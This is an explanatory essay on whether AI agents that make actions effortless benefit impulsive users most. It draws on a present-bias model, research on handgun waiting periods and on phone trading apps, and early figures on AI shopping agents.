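# Do AI agents that make action effortless help impulsive users most?

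## Friction, impulsiveness and how to tell who gains

Friction is the time, effort, skill, money or discomfort it takes to get from wanting to do something to having done it. Examples include long forms, fees, waiting periods and the months it takes to learn programming. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying things, filing documents or running code, rather than only giving answers. They can remove much of this friction at once, because the user says what they want and the software carries out the steps. When an action gets easier, more people do it, but it is harder to say which people.

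A common worry is that the extra actions come mostly from people who are angry or tempted, or who seldom think far ahead, and who would have dropped the idea if it had taken an afternoon. If so, the effort required had been filtering out passing impulses, and agents remove that filter. Economists have modelled parts of this for decades, but few studies measure how much thought people gave to an action before taking it. Much of the evidence comes from changes that made acting harder or easier, such as handgun waiting periods and the use of AI to draft court filings.

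### Small hurdles and load-bearing ones

The usual starting point is Scott Alexander's blog post *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009). On a visit to China, Alexander got past the internet censorship from a café with a free online proxy that anyone able to follow instructions could have used. Alexander thinks the censorship can still work because a small nuisance puts off casual browsers, and those who bother to look for a proxy probably distrust the government already. The post also gives commercial examples. Shops advertise an $800 television with a $200 rebate, knowing that many buyers will never send in the form. In an auction experiment by Prelec and Simester, people bid twice as much for the same prize with a credit card as with cash.

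The proxy sorts people by conviction, but the rebate form doesn't, since nearly every buyer would like $200 and those who miss out are just busy or disorganised. Having to hand over cash restrains impulsive people, while the rebate form stops the same sort of person from collecting money. Alexander admitted having no unifying theory of why small hurdles matter so much, and the post rests on anecdote plus one experiment.

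In *Levels of Friction* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz sets out a scale of friction and applies it to AI. Level 0 covers what happens by default, level 1 what is legal and easy, and level 2 what is available but annoying. Higher levels run through degrees of illegality to level 6, the physically impossible. Mowshowitz thinks current AI mostly moves level 2 tasks to level 1 or close to 0. Mowshowitz normally prefers less friction and would happily hand all paperwork to a machine, but makes an exception for friction that is "load bearing", meaning that some institution depends on it. Such friction may limit antisocial acts or keep people from exploiting a generous returns policy at scale. It may give a gesture meaning, as with a handwritten thank-you note, or ration a scarce resource, such as an employer's attention to job applications. It may also keep two alternatives in balance, so that making only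 one easier would lead more people to choose it.

That argument does not depend on the worry about impulsive people, though the two are easy to confuse. If every applicant sends 500 applications, the employer's inbox is useless whether or not the applicants thought hard about each job. Load-bearing friction can therefore fail through sheer numbers. The claim that the *wrong* people get through is an additional one and needs its own evidence.

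The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written the most about friction that should be removed, which the economist Richard Thaler calls sludge. In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), Sunstein used the term for friction of any size that people meet when they want to go in some direction, good or bad. His *Sludge Audits* (2020) narrowed it to "excessive or unjustified frictions". The narrower sense is the useful one here, so sludge means friction, such as needless paperwork, that keeps people from something that would benefit them. As *Sludge and transaction costs* points out, this sense excludes hurdles that help people control themselves. Such hurdles are deliberate friction, which somebody adds so that people think, wait or show commitment before acting. A nudge is the wider category, any change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without banning anything or changing prices much.

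Sunstein's 2019 essay is mostly an attack on paperwork, of which the US federal government imposed 9.78 billion hours in 2015, but it also sets out the best reasons for keeping some. Two of those reasons bear on who gets through. Waiting times and "are you sure?" prompts can check recklessness, and an ordeal can screen for need, because people who queue for hours presumably want the thing badly. Sunstein found most defences of such friction better in principle than in practice. The screening argument, for example, is weak for federal college aid, because many students give up on the long form and giving up is poor evidence that they needed the money less.

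Studies occasionally show who dropped out. Wie and Kim, whom Sunstein cites, examined a compulsory cooling-off period for divorce in South Korea. Couples who cited personality differences or money troubles responded to the delay, while those who cited dishonesty, abuse or conflict with relatives showed no significant response. This fits the idea that waiting filters out weaker reasons, though nobody measured how hastily either group had decided.

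### Agents and low-deliberation users

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, required a system to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (in practice, using software tools at least three times on its own), change something outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions across different tasks. Its most relevant distinction for friction is that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. If a chatbot drafts a complaint, the user still has to file it, which gives them another chance to reconsider.

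AI use is moving towards agents. The *Economic Index June 2026 Report* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a shift within one year from mostly conversation to a growing share of long-running tasks. Much of the research on who benefits from AI tested chatbots, or no AI at all, so participants still had to do some of the work that agents can take over.

A low-deliberation user acts with little thought about consequences. This can be a lasting trait. According to *Procrastination and Impatience*, most economists see taking small early rewards and putting off chores as two facets of one phenomenon, with very impatient people prone to both. It can also be a passing state. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves an agent's requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". The same person might read every request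 when there is more time.

Researchers can compare how impulsive people generally are, but almost everyone acts with little deliberation some of the time, so a personality questionnaire will miss many impulsive acts. A delay gives anger time to pass, but it helps less if someone will be just as impatient next week. AI agents may also change how impulsive a person is at the time. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* summarises research in which dealing with AI agents made consumers prefer earlier outcomes. The researchers acknowledge other possible explanations outside the laboratory, for instance that customers of financial apps watch prices more closely than people who visit a bank branch.

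### What "uplift" can mean

Uplift is the difference a tool makes to how often people act or succeed, though others use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper, where it means any rise in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute's usage, which concerns help to bad actors. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes improvement, and prefer "treatment effect", which can be negative.

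To tell who gains, it helps to look separately at actions, successes, and regret or harm, because an increase in one need not come with an increase in the others. GCDI's *When AI Makes Us More Active, We Risk Being Less Wise* describes a study of people bidding for work in which some of the most active bidding patterns were associated with better results for less experienced workers and worse results for experienced ones. A count of bids would have shown more activity in both groups but not the difference in their results.

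Regret also needs careful interpretation, because users can regret what the agent did or what they asked it to do. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), who used a general-purpose agent, felt "delegation regret" more over actions they had not authorised than over wrong output. An impulsive user's regret is about a request that the agent carried out exactly as asked, so a log of the agent's mistakes would not record it.

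Differential uplift is the gap in uplift between two groups, here low-deliberation and careful users. It depends on the added actors, the people who act only once friction falls. A rise in the total does not identify them, and even a good experiment may not. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that an average near zero can hide large gains and losses in different groups, and that testing for a difference between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed to test for the main effect. In one of its examples, a trial large enough to detect a moderate overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts, so a finding of "no difference between groups" is often uninformative.

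### A model of two kinds of action

Present bias means giving more weight to costs and rewards that arrive now than to all later ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Almost everyone picks the seven hours if asked in February, but on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. In the paper's model, a person adds up wellbeing over time but multiplies everything after the present moment by β. With β = 1 there is no bias, and with β = 0.5 the person counts all later costs and rewards at half their value.

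The same bias can make people act too early in some settings and too late in others. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine four Saturdays with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer. With a coupon for a single film, an unbiased person waits for the 13. A person with β = 0.5 who doesn't foresee their own impatience takes the 8, because on that Saturday the later film feels worth only half of 13. If each must instead skip one film to write a report, the unbiased person writes it on the first Saturday and misses the 3, while the biased person keeps putting it off and misses the 13.

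What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of anything. Take a temptation first. It brings pleasure *p* now, hassle *f* now and harm *H* to the same person later, so the person acts if

$$p > f + \beta H.$$

Suppose *H* is 10, *f* is 4, and *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 20 across people. Careful people (β = 1) act when *p* is above 14, and impulsive people (β = 0.5) act when it is above 9. If an agent removes the hassle (*f* = 0), those thresholds drop to 10 and 5.

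The other kind of action puts the effort first and the reward *B* later, as with claiming a benefit or building something. The person acts if

$$\beta B > f.$$

With *B* again spread evenly from 0 to 20 and *f* at 4, careful users act when *B* is above 4, while impulsive users act only when it is above 8. Without the hassle, both act for any reward.

| Share who act | Careful (β = 1) | Impulsive (β = 0.5) |
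|---|---|---|
| Temptation, with hassle | 30% | 55% |
| Temptation, hassle removed | 50% | 75% |
| Effort first, with hassle | 80% | 60% |
| Effort first, hassle removed | 100% | 100% |

In the temptation, both groups gain 20 points. In relative terms the careful gain more, rising by two-thirds (from 30 to 50) while the impulsive rise by about a third (from 55 to 75), so the choice of measure can change the conclusion. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare from a long-run view that weighs all moments equally, so an act is a mistake if its harm exceeds its pleasure. The added careful actors get between 10 and 14 of pleasure for a harm of 10. The added impulsive actors get between 5 and 9 for the same harm, so they all have reason for regret.

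In this example, the impulsive group still gains on average. More than half of its members would have given in anyway, and the agent saves each of them a hassle of 4. Averaged over the whole group, that saving is 2.2 and the loss from new mistakes is 0.6, so the net gain is 1.6, the same as the careful group's. Counting only the people who act because of the agent would wrongly suggest that it hurt the impulsive group. These figures leave out any harm the act does to others.

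In the effort-first case the impulsive gain 40 points and the careful 20. This is a good result for benefit claims, because everyone who newly claims comes out ahead, which is the argument against sludge. But the same increase does harm when the projects hurt other people. Writing malicious software used to take a lot of dull work before any payoff. Present bias, which leads people into temptation, also led many of them to give up on that work, and this gave potential victims some protection. A fast agent may also turn a project into a temptation, because the reward is no longer far off when a month's work takes a minute.

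Some of these results depend heavily on the even spread. The impulsive and the careful tie in the temptation example only because as many people have temptations between 5 and 9 as between 10 and 14. If weaker temptations are more common, with numbers falling linearly to zero at 20, the share who act rises by about 26 percentage points among the impulsive and 16 among the careful. If the slope is reversed, the rises are about 14 and 24 points. The finding on regret holds under any spread, but only because the hassle of 4 is smaller than the 5 units of harm that the impulsive ignore. With a mild bias of β = 0.9, the added actions lie between 9 and 13, and under an even spread only a quarter of them are mistakes.

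The result is more robust when the effort comes before the reward. If an agent removes the hassle entirely, the careful group adds everyone with a reward below 4, and the impulsive group adds everyone with a reward below 8. The impulsive group therefore gains at least as much whenever the two groups have the same distribution of rewards, though the factor of exactly two comes from assuming that rewards are evenly spread. If the agent only halves the hassle, the careful group adds those with rewards between 2 and 4, and the impulsive group adds those between 4 and 8. The careful group could then gain more if most rewards are small.

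Probably the weakest assumption is a different one: that an agent removes the same hassle for everybody and works equally well for everybody.

### Three rival answers

One view is that impulsive people gain most. Both the effort-first arithmetic and the picture of hurdles as filters support it. If it is right, people who act only once a hurdle is removed will have thought less, cared less and regretted more than those who acted before, and they will be the first to stop if the hurdle returns.

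Another possibility is that **careful users gain most, because they direct and check the agent better**. An experiment by Anand and Idan (2026), *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, supports something close to this. They randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Access to the model raised performance on average, but only participants who were good at eliciting, filtering and verifying its output gained much, and the others gained little or even lost. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites small-scale evidence from computing courses that the benefit may depend on metacognitive ability, meaning how well students monitor their own thinking. Metacognitive ability is closer to deliberation than most measures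 in this literature.

Usage data give weaker support for the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* says that people who have used Claude longer attempt higher-value tasks and succeed more often. According to the news site The Decoder, their success rate is about 4 percentage points higher after statistical controls, with Claude judging from transcripts whether each conversation reached its goal. However, experienced users are not necessarily careful ones, and letting an agent run unchecked is a poor sign of carelessness. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it proceed without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users grant more freedom as they gain experience.

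All of this evidence is about whether people succeed, whereas the first answer is mainly about how many actions they take. Both could be true, because most of the attempts that agents add could come from impulsive people while most of the added successes go to careful people. How much the failed attempts matter depends on the action. A failed lawsuit still costs the defendant money, but a failed hacking attempt may harm nobody.

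**Agents may also supply deliberation that users lack.** An agent might point out that a claim has expired, or ask whether the buyer already owns the thing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Can Help Us Live More Deliberately* argues that agents can do this if some friction remains to trigger reflection. Designers have tried versions of this. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists programming tools that make users explain or predict AI-written code, and a writing tool that is slower to accept short prompts, so that writers contribute more of their own first.

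A classroom study provides the best evidence that supplying judgement can help the people who have least of it. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise a person needs to sort good AI output from bad before learning from it. They argue that when users must supply this expertise themselves, the gap between strong and weak users widens. They cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs asked an AI mentor similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. High performers did better and low performers did worse. In Dang and Nguyen's own study, half of a first-year economics course at a British university received AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides that a named teaching assistant had checked. Marks on that half rose by 2.34 out of 50 relative to the other half and the previous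 year, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of the marks.

Low marks don't necessarily mean low deliberation, and the study's design cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of having extra material. The larger limitation is that a person did the checking. It remains unclear whether an agent can do this for its own user, or whether someone in a hurry would listen.

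## Handgun waiting periods

In most US states, a customer who passes an instant background check can leave the shop with a handgun the same day. Other states impose a fixed waiting period or require a permit that takes time to process. In 2012 these delays ran from two days to about six months. Waiting periods are among the closest things to a direct test of whether delay stops impulsive people in particular, because they don't change the gun, its price or the buyer's right to own it.

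A delay could save lives because someone who wants a gun in order to hurt somebody may calm down before it is ready. It might also deter people who are impulsive by temperament from buying a gun, even if they have no violent plans, so that they have none within reach during a quarrel months later.

### The surge of 2012–2013

In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2018) based their study on a sudden rise in demand for guns. Barack Obama won re-election on 6 November 2012, and on 14 December a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Many Americans expected stricter gun laws or felt a greater need to defend themselves, and gun sales reached record levels. Sales fell back after 17 April 2013, when the Senate rejected the main gun control bills.

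Demand rose across the whole country, but only some states had delays, and those states had them before the surge began. This is the design's main strength, because legislators often pass gun laws in response to violence, which makes it hard to separate a law's effect from that of whatever prompted it. Koenig and Schindler could instead compare how far sales and homicides moved from their earlier course in states with and without delays.

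There is no national register of handgun sales, so the two economists used the background checks that licensed dealers must run. Their main sample covered 39 states and the District of Columbia. The checks are an imperfect measure because about 22% of gun sales are private sales in states that don't require checks for them. The economists used death certificates from 3,050 counties to measure homicides.

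In the 2018 draft, delays lowered handgun sales during the surge by about 14% and homicides by 3% in the states that had them. Both estimates fell before publication. *States that implemented gun control laws after Sandy Hook shooting had lower homicide rates* (Rozsa, 2021), a Salon article, gives the later estimate for sales as 7% to 8%. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023), the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, puts the fall in homicides at 2%. The estimated number of lives that delays in every state would have saved over the six months fell from about 280 to about 200.

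The draft contains several checks on whether the delays were responsible. Handgun homicides fell while other homicides did not change, so a general decline in violence in those states is an unlikely explanation. The gap does not appear in the same months a year earlier, or after Obama's first election in 2008. Koenig and Schindler also found no significant rebound in sales in the delay states over the following six months, so buyers did not simply wait for the panic to end.

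### The case for impulsive buyers

The fall in sales shows that delays stopped some purchases. To argue that impulsive people would have made those purchases, Koenig and Schindler compare two imaginary buyers, one of them fully rational. The rational buyer expects to own the gun for years, so a wait of a few days should hardly affect the decision. In their model, this buyer also ignores a brief panic if the gun will arrive only after the panic has passed.

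The other buyer has present bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handgun costs $500 and never wears out, and that the buyer counts everything after today at 90% of its value. Paying tomorrow instead of today then feels like saving $50. If the shop hands over the gun at once, buying today brings an extra day of ownership now, and a frightened buyer who values that day at $52 buys. With a three-day wait, the extra day lies in the future and counts for only $46.80, so the buyer puts off paying until tomorrow. The next day the buyer makes the same calculation and delays again, and someone who doesn't foresee this never buys.

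Any wait has this effect, and a longer one adds little. In the earlier temptation example, delaying the pleasure as well as the harm would cut the share of impulsive people who act from 55% to 10%, while the share of careful people who act would stay at 30%. Such a delay therefore deters impulsive people much more selectively than a fee or a form does.

Sales rose in the delay states too, though by less. To explain this, Koenig and Schindler add projection bias, the tendency to assume that today's feelings will last. In their model, only buyers who expect to stay as frightened as they are now will order a gun that they can't have until later.

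This part of the argument is weak. The surge lasted about six months, and the longest wait was two weeks or less in seven of the nine places with delays in the sales sample. A rational buyer could therefore expect to still be worried when the gun arrived. Fear of a ban is also a sensible reason to order early, whatever the wait. According to the draft, a lasting change in demand could replace projection bias, although the model would still need present bias.

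The best test of present bias is the effect of short delays. In the draft, sales fall by about 17% when the delay states are limited to those with waits of up to 10 days. The fall is 6% with a 7-day limit and 7% with a 3-day limit, and neither estimate is statistically significant. The change from 17% to 6% comes from removing California and the District of Columbia, which leaves only Florida, Minnesota and Nebraska as delay states. Three states are too few to settle whether short delays reduce sales, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the overall 14%. Tilburg University's *Delay laws on firearms purchases save lives* (2021), which announced the accepted version, reports that the effect appears with both brief and longer delays.

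Koenig and Schindler also used Google searches for "gun store" to check whether people in the delay states simply wanted guns less. After adjusting for differences in population, they found no difference in searches between the two groups of states during the surge. Without that adjustment, searches rose by about a fifth less in the delay states, so the finding depends on the adjustment being right. They infer that people in both groups intended to buy, and that more of those in the delay states failed to follow through.

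Present-biased people would be expected to fail to follow through on a planned purchase, but careful people do it too. Someone may look up a gun shop, learn that a permit takes a month, and sensibly decide not to buy. Permit fees ranged from $10 to several hundred dollars, and a delayed purchase usually means a second trip. The model assumes that these burdens hardly differ between states. If they do differ, part of the fall in sales is an ordinary response to the added expense and inconvenience.

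The fall in killings was significant only among victims aged 40 to 59, who are less likely than younger adults to die in gang or other organised crime. Most of the fall among women was in fatal shootings at home. For both sexes, almost half of the fall was in killings that police reports attributed to arguments, though the figure for women is not statistically significant. Among men, some of the fall was in killings connected with gangs and other crimes.

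Koenig and Schindler connect this with psychological research showing that people who are impulsive in one area of life tend to be impulsive in others. A person who buys a gun on impulse may later fire it on impulse. This is plausible, but nobody measured the buyers' impulsiveness, and the data do not link any killing to a gun bought during the surge. In the abstract of the published paper, they say only that impulsive consumers are "likely" to explain the lower sales.

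### Larger effects, and none

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, found a much larger effect. They followed every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014 and estimated that the laws cut gun homicides by about 17%. They separately studied the Brady Act, which imposed a federal five-day wait on handgun purchases between 1994 and 1998. Because some states already had a wait and others used instant checks, the act created a new waiting period in only 19 states. Gun homicides fell by 17% there as well. Non-gun homicides did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people used other weapons instead.

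The 17% estimate from Luca and his co-authors is the effect on gun homicides of having a waiting period at all. The 2% estimate from Koenig and Schindler is the effect on all homicides of one six-month gap in sales, beyond any difference the laws had already been making for years, so it leaves out the lives that a waiting period saves in ordinary times.

Other researchers have found no effect on homicide. Ludwig and Cook's 2000 study of the Brady Act found no clear evidence that it had reduced violent crime. Luca and colleagues attribute this result to misclassified states. They coded 16 states differently, partly because Ludwig and Cook had counted some states that already had a waiting period as newly affected. Edwards and colleagues studied delay laws since the 1990s and found fewer gun suicides but, according to a University of Alabama at Birmingham statement on their work, "no consistent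 evidence" that waiting periods reduce homicides.

A small effect on homicide would not be surprising, because a waiting period at a licensed dealer doesn't delay somebody who already owns a gun or gets one elsewhere. Even so, Philip Cook, co-author of the 2000 study, was fairly positive about the newer evidence. Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* quotes him as grading the research on waiting periods "a B or B-plus".

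The more serious doubt is about why the laws had an effect. Matthew Makarios, a criminologist interviewed by the news service HealthDay, called the Luca study rigorous but said it shows only that crime dropped after the laws took effect, not why. Malhotra told the same outlet that waits of two to three days seemed to work as well as waits of four to seven. Present bias predicts this, since the first day of waiting should have most of the effect, but so does anger that fades within two days. The result therefore doesn't show whether the waits stopped impulsive people or ordinary people having a bad week.

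RAND, a research organisation, has reviewed this literature for ten years. In 2020, its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate". RAND researchers later reached a more cautious conclusion. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) modelled six classes of gun law together and found that each one's effect was generally small and uncertain, but that moving from the most permissive combination of laws to the most restrictive was associated with about 20% fewer gun deaths.

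The final edition of RAND's review, published in January 2026, drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND (2026) reported greater confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, a summary on the military news site We Are The Mighty, lists waiting periods among the policies that limit access to guns in moments of crisis.

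Permit laws are weaker evidence about delay than they may seem, because a permit also requires an application and usually a fee, which can deter people who are not impulsive. Koenig and Schindler grouped permits with waiting periods, as did Luca and colleagues in many cases. But Luca and colleagues also report that the effect they found is not confined to permit states, which is some evidence that waiting matters by itself.

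### Suicide, and the next state

The evidence that waiting periods save lives is more consistent for suicide than for homicide, but estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. Arnold and Priestley (2025), as reported in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) estimates a 12% reduction in gun suicides.

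The fall in total suicides suggests that most people stopped by a delay do not later die by another method. Hadah and colleagues also found no rise in suicides by other methods after states adopted waiting periods, and the UAB statement reports no evidence that people switch methods. Luca and colleagues are less sure, because some of their estimates point to partial substitution of other methods.

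In the 2026 study, gun suicides rose by 4.5% when states repealed their waiting periods, as expected, but other suicides rose by 12.6%. A law about buying guns has no obvious way of causing the second increase, which is a reason for caution about the findings. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that the results for adoption and repeal don't match, and suggest that other policies may have changed alongside the waiting periods.

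Age is an indirect indicator of impulsiveness. In *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, Donohue, Cai and Ravi found that delays reduced gun suicides by 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34, and that the effect weakened with age. They attribute this to greater impulsiveness among young adults, and warn that the statistical methods in earlier studies may have inflated the estimates. Hadah and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with a particularly large fall of 40% among people aged 55 and over. Age would be a rough guide even if the two studies agreed, because an older person can also be in a crisis that passes.

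Displacement, in which people get around a barrier by another route, is easier to see when comparing places. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had the largest effects on suicide in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Guns remained easier to get closer to the border. They conclude that a regional or national waiting period would save more lives than separate state laws.

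Koenig and Schindler looked for signs that delayed buyers were getting handguns elsewhere and found few. Handgun buyers, unlike buyers of rifles and shotguns, must buy in their home state, so the nearest legal alternative was often a private sale at a gun show. Searches for "gun show" did not shift towards the delay states during the surge. When they dropped delay-state counties that border a state without delays, their homicide results hardly changed. Proximity may matter less for homicide than for suicide, or six months may have been too short for an effect to appear.

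For AI agents, these results suggest that delays will help most with passing states, such as the anger behind a complaint, because the user may feel differently the next day. They will help less when users can easily avoid them. If one company's agent makes its users wait, they may be able to give the same instruction to a competitor's agent within a minute, which is much easier than travelling 50 miles. A delay that a court or a shop imposes on every request is harder to avoid. The effect also depends on whether the user has to act again after the wait. A gun buyer has to go back to the shop and can decide not to, but an agent could complete the order automatically after its user has forgotten about it.

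## Trading by phone and shopping by AI agent

Waiting periods slow purchases down, whereas phone trading apps sped them up several years before AI agents arrived. Investors could already buy shares from a computer, so the apps saved them little more than the trip to a desk, but they still seem to have changed what people bought.

*Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) uses data on customers of two large German banks, which launched their apps in 2010 and 2013. The data run to 2017 and cover about 10 million trades by 150,000 investors, just over 18,000 of whom used an app at least once. The banks recorded how customers placed each trade, information that few earlier studies had.

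### The same investor in the same month

The people who took up the apps were unusual before they used them, so simply comparing phone trades with all other trades would be misleading. They made about ten trades a month, while other customers made five. They were also eight years younger on average, and 95% were men. Lottery-type assets made up 12% of their purchases and 7% of other customers'. These are cheap assets whose prices swing widely and occasionally jump, giving buyers a small chance of a large gain. Even if the apps had no effect, phone trades would have looked more like gambling because keener gamblers had chosen the phone.

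Comparing all phone purchases with all computer purchases can exaggerate the phone's effect. Suppose lottery-type assets make up 5% of a cautious investor's purchases on a computer and 10% on a phone. For a bold investor, the shares are 30% on a computer and 35% on a phone. The phone adds 5 points for each of them. But if the cautious investor makes 90 of 100 purchases on the computer and the bold one makes 90 of 100 on the phone, lottery-type assets make up 7.5% of all computer purchases and 32.5% of all phone purchases. That gap is 25 points, five times the phone's actual effect.

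Kalda and colleagues avoided this by comparing investors with themselves. In simplified form, their model is

$$y = b \cdot \text{phone} + \delta_{it}.$$

Here *y* describes a purchase, for instance whether the asset bought was lottery-type, and *phone* is 1 for a phone trade and 0 for any other. The term δ is a separate baseline for each investor *i* in each month *t*. It accounts for everything about the person that stays the same during that month, including temperament, income and any recent taste for risk. The coefficient *b* is therefore the average difference in *y* between a person's phone trades and their other trades in the same month.

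| Purchase | App users' level before the app | Difference on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and share funds | 68% | +15.9 points |
| Lottery-type assets | 12% | +5.6 points |
| Assets in the top tenth for past-year returns | 17% | +8.7 points |
| Assets in the bottom tenth for past-year returns | 9% | +6.6 points |

For lottery-type assets, the simple comparison had given 7.8 points, so most of the gap survives. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, however. Looser versions of the same-person comparison give 1.4 and 3.4 points. The strictest version gives 5.6, but it rests on people who traded both by phone and in some other way within a single month, and Kalda and colleagues acknowledge that these people may not be typical. (The paper's introduction puts the increase at 67% of the usual level, but its results section gives 47%.)

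Although riskier, the assets bought by phone returned 0.6 percentage points less relative to the market than the same investors' other purchases, assuming each asset was held for a year. Their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, was also 0.14 lower. The average ratio for app users was 0.39.

### Impulsive people and impulsive moments

Comparing people with themselves rules out differences between people, but a person's mood or situation can still differ from one trade to the next. Somebody who feels lucky on the train home will trade by phone because the phone is at hand. If they would otherwise have made the same trade at a desk that evening, the app changed only where and when they traded.

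One of the banks launched its app at different times for iPhone and Android, which makes it possible to test whether investors only moved their riskier trades to the phone. If they had, their remaining trades should have become safer once the app reached their type of phone. A little over 15% of app users' trades were by phone, and the assets in those trades were 7.4 percentage points more volatile, so moving them would have lowered the volatility of the rest by about 1.1 points (0.15 × 7.4). The estimated change is a rise of 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4, which is good evidence that investors took on more risk overall.

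For lottery-type assets, the same test is too imprecise to be conclusive. The expected fall is only 0.8 points, and the estimated fall is 0.3, plus or minus about 0.9. A second comparison, between early and late users of the app, found slightly more lottery-type purchases on other devices after people began trading by phone. Kalda and colleagues suggest that investors carried habits from the phone over to the computer. But these investors chose when to start trading by phone, so a growing appetite for risk could explain both that decision and the increase in purchases.

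The best hint about deliberation comes from the time of day. From 5 p.m. to 10 p.m., the effects of the phone were on average about two and a half times as large as during market hours. Kalda and colleagues attribute this to tiredness and relaxed surroundings, which make people rely more on quick, intuitive thinking. The closing of the national exchanges probably doesn't explain the larger evening effects, because the effects were weaker between 8 and 9 a.m., when the exchanges are also closed. Comparing only trades made at the same hour cuts the difference in lottery-type purchases to 2.1 points. Dimmock, a finance researcher who commented on the paper, also considered the results consistent with impulsive decisions.

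The evidence did not support three other explanations. The apps displayed shares that had recently risen or fallen sharply, but the effects barely changed when the economists left out each day's biggest winners and losers. The small screen was not responsible, because trades on iPads showed similar effects. Novelty was not responsible either, because the effects were as strong two years after a person's first phone trade as at the beginning.

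The effects were on average 23% stronger among the half of investors who had been with their bank for less time, after allowing for age. This is some evidence of differential uplift, but newer customers may be careful people who know little about investing. The effects were also strong among the more experienced half, which does not fit the idea that only a small impulsive group responds. Together with the evening results, this suggests that ordinary investors use their phones to trade at impulsive moments, though nobody measured how much thought went into any trade.

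The study is about the mix of purchases, so it doesn't show how many trades the apps added. Barber and Odean's 2002 study, which Kalda and colleagues cite, is more relevant to that question. Investors who switched from trading by phone to trading online began to trade more often and less profitably. They had chosen to switch, though, and may have been planning to trade more anyway.

### How many people let an agent buy

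AI shopping agents promise to remove more work than a trading app does, since they also search and fill in forms. Two agents that can make purchases, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collects what three large companies told investors about such agents that autumn. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, reported that outside agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of a total of 320 million orders, or fewer than two in every million. The delivery company DoorDash had received "maybe several hundred orders in total" from agents. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number from agents "very non-material".

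These services have little friction left to remove. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, told Osmonbekov that people who want something immediately will find it easier to order it without an agent. Planning a holiday, by contrast, takes hours, but Airbnb's Chesky said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips.

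An impulsive user who suddenly wants a pizza can already order one with almost no effort, and explaining the order to an agent could take longer than tapping the app. Agents save the most time on long, dull shopping tasks, such as comparing a dozen washing machines or finding a cheaper insurer. These resemble the effort-first tasks in the earlier model, so an agent that finally gets an impatient person to change insurer helps that person.

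Other figures suggest that agents are popular elsewhere. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people had used Muse by October, and demand was so high that the payments company Stripe had to raise credit limits (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Using Muse doesn't necessarily mean buying anything with it. Stripe has also announced that agents' purchases through Link, its payment service, grew 38-fold in a month. But it gave no absolute numbers, and a rise from 10 purchases to 380 would also be 38-fold (Brodzinski, *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer*, 2026).

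Take-up is low partly because some shops block agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Amazon blocks Muse from its website, while Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, lets Muse users pay through its checkout. Shoppers may therefore use agents more in small shops than the delivery companies' figures suggest. Blocked access doesn't explain those figures, because Uber and DoorDash have had interfaces for agents for months, according to Brodzinski.

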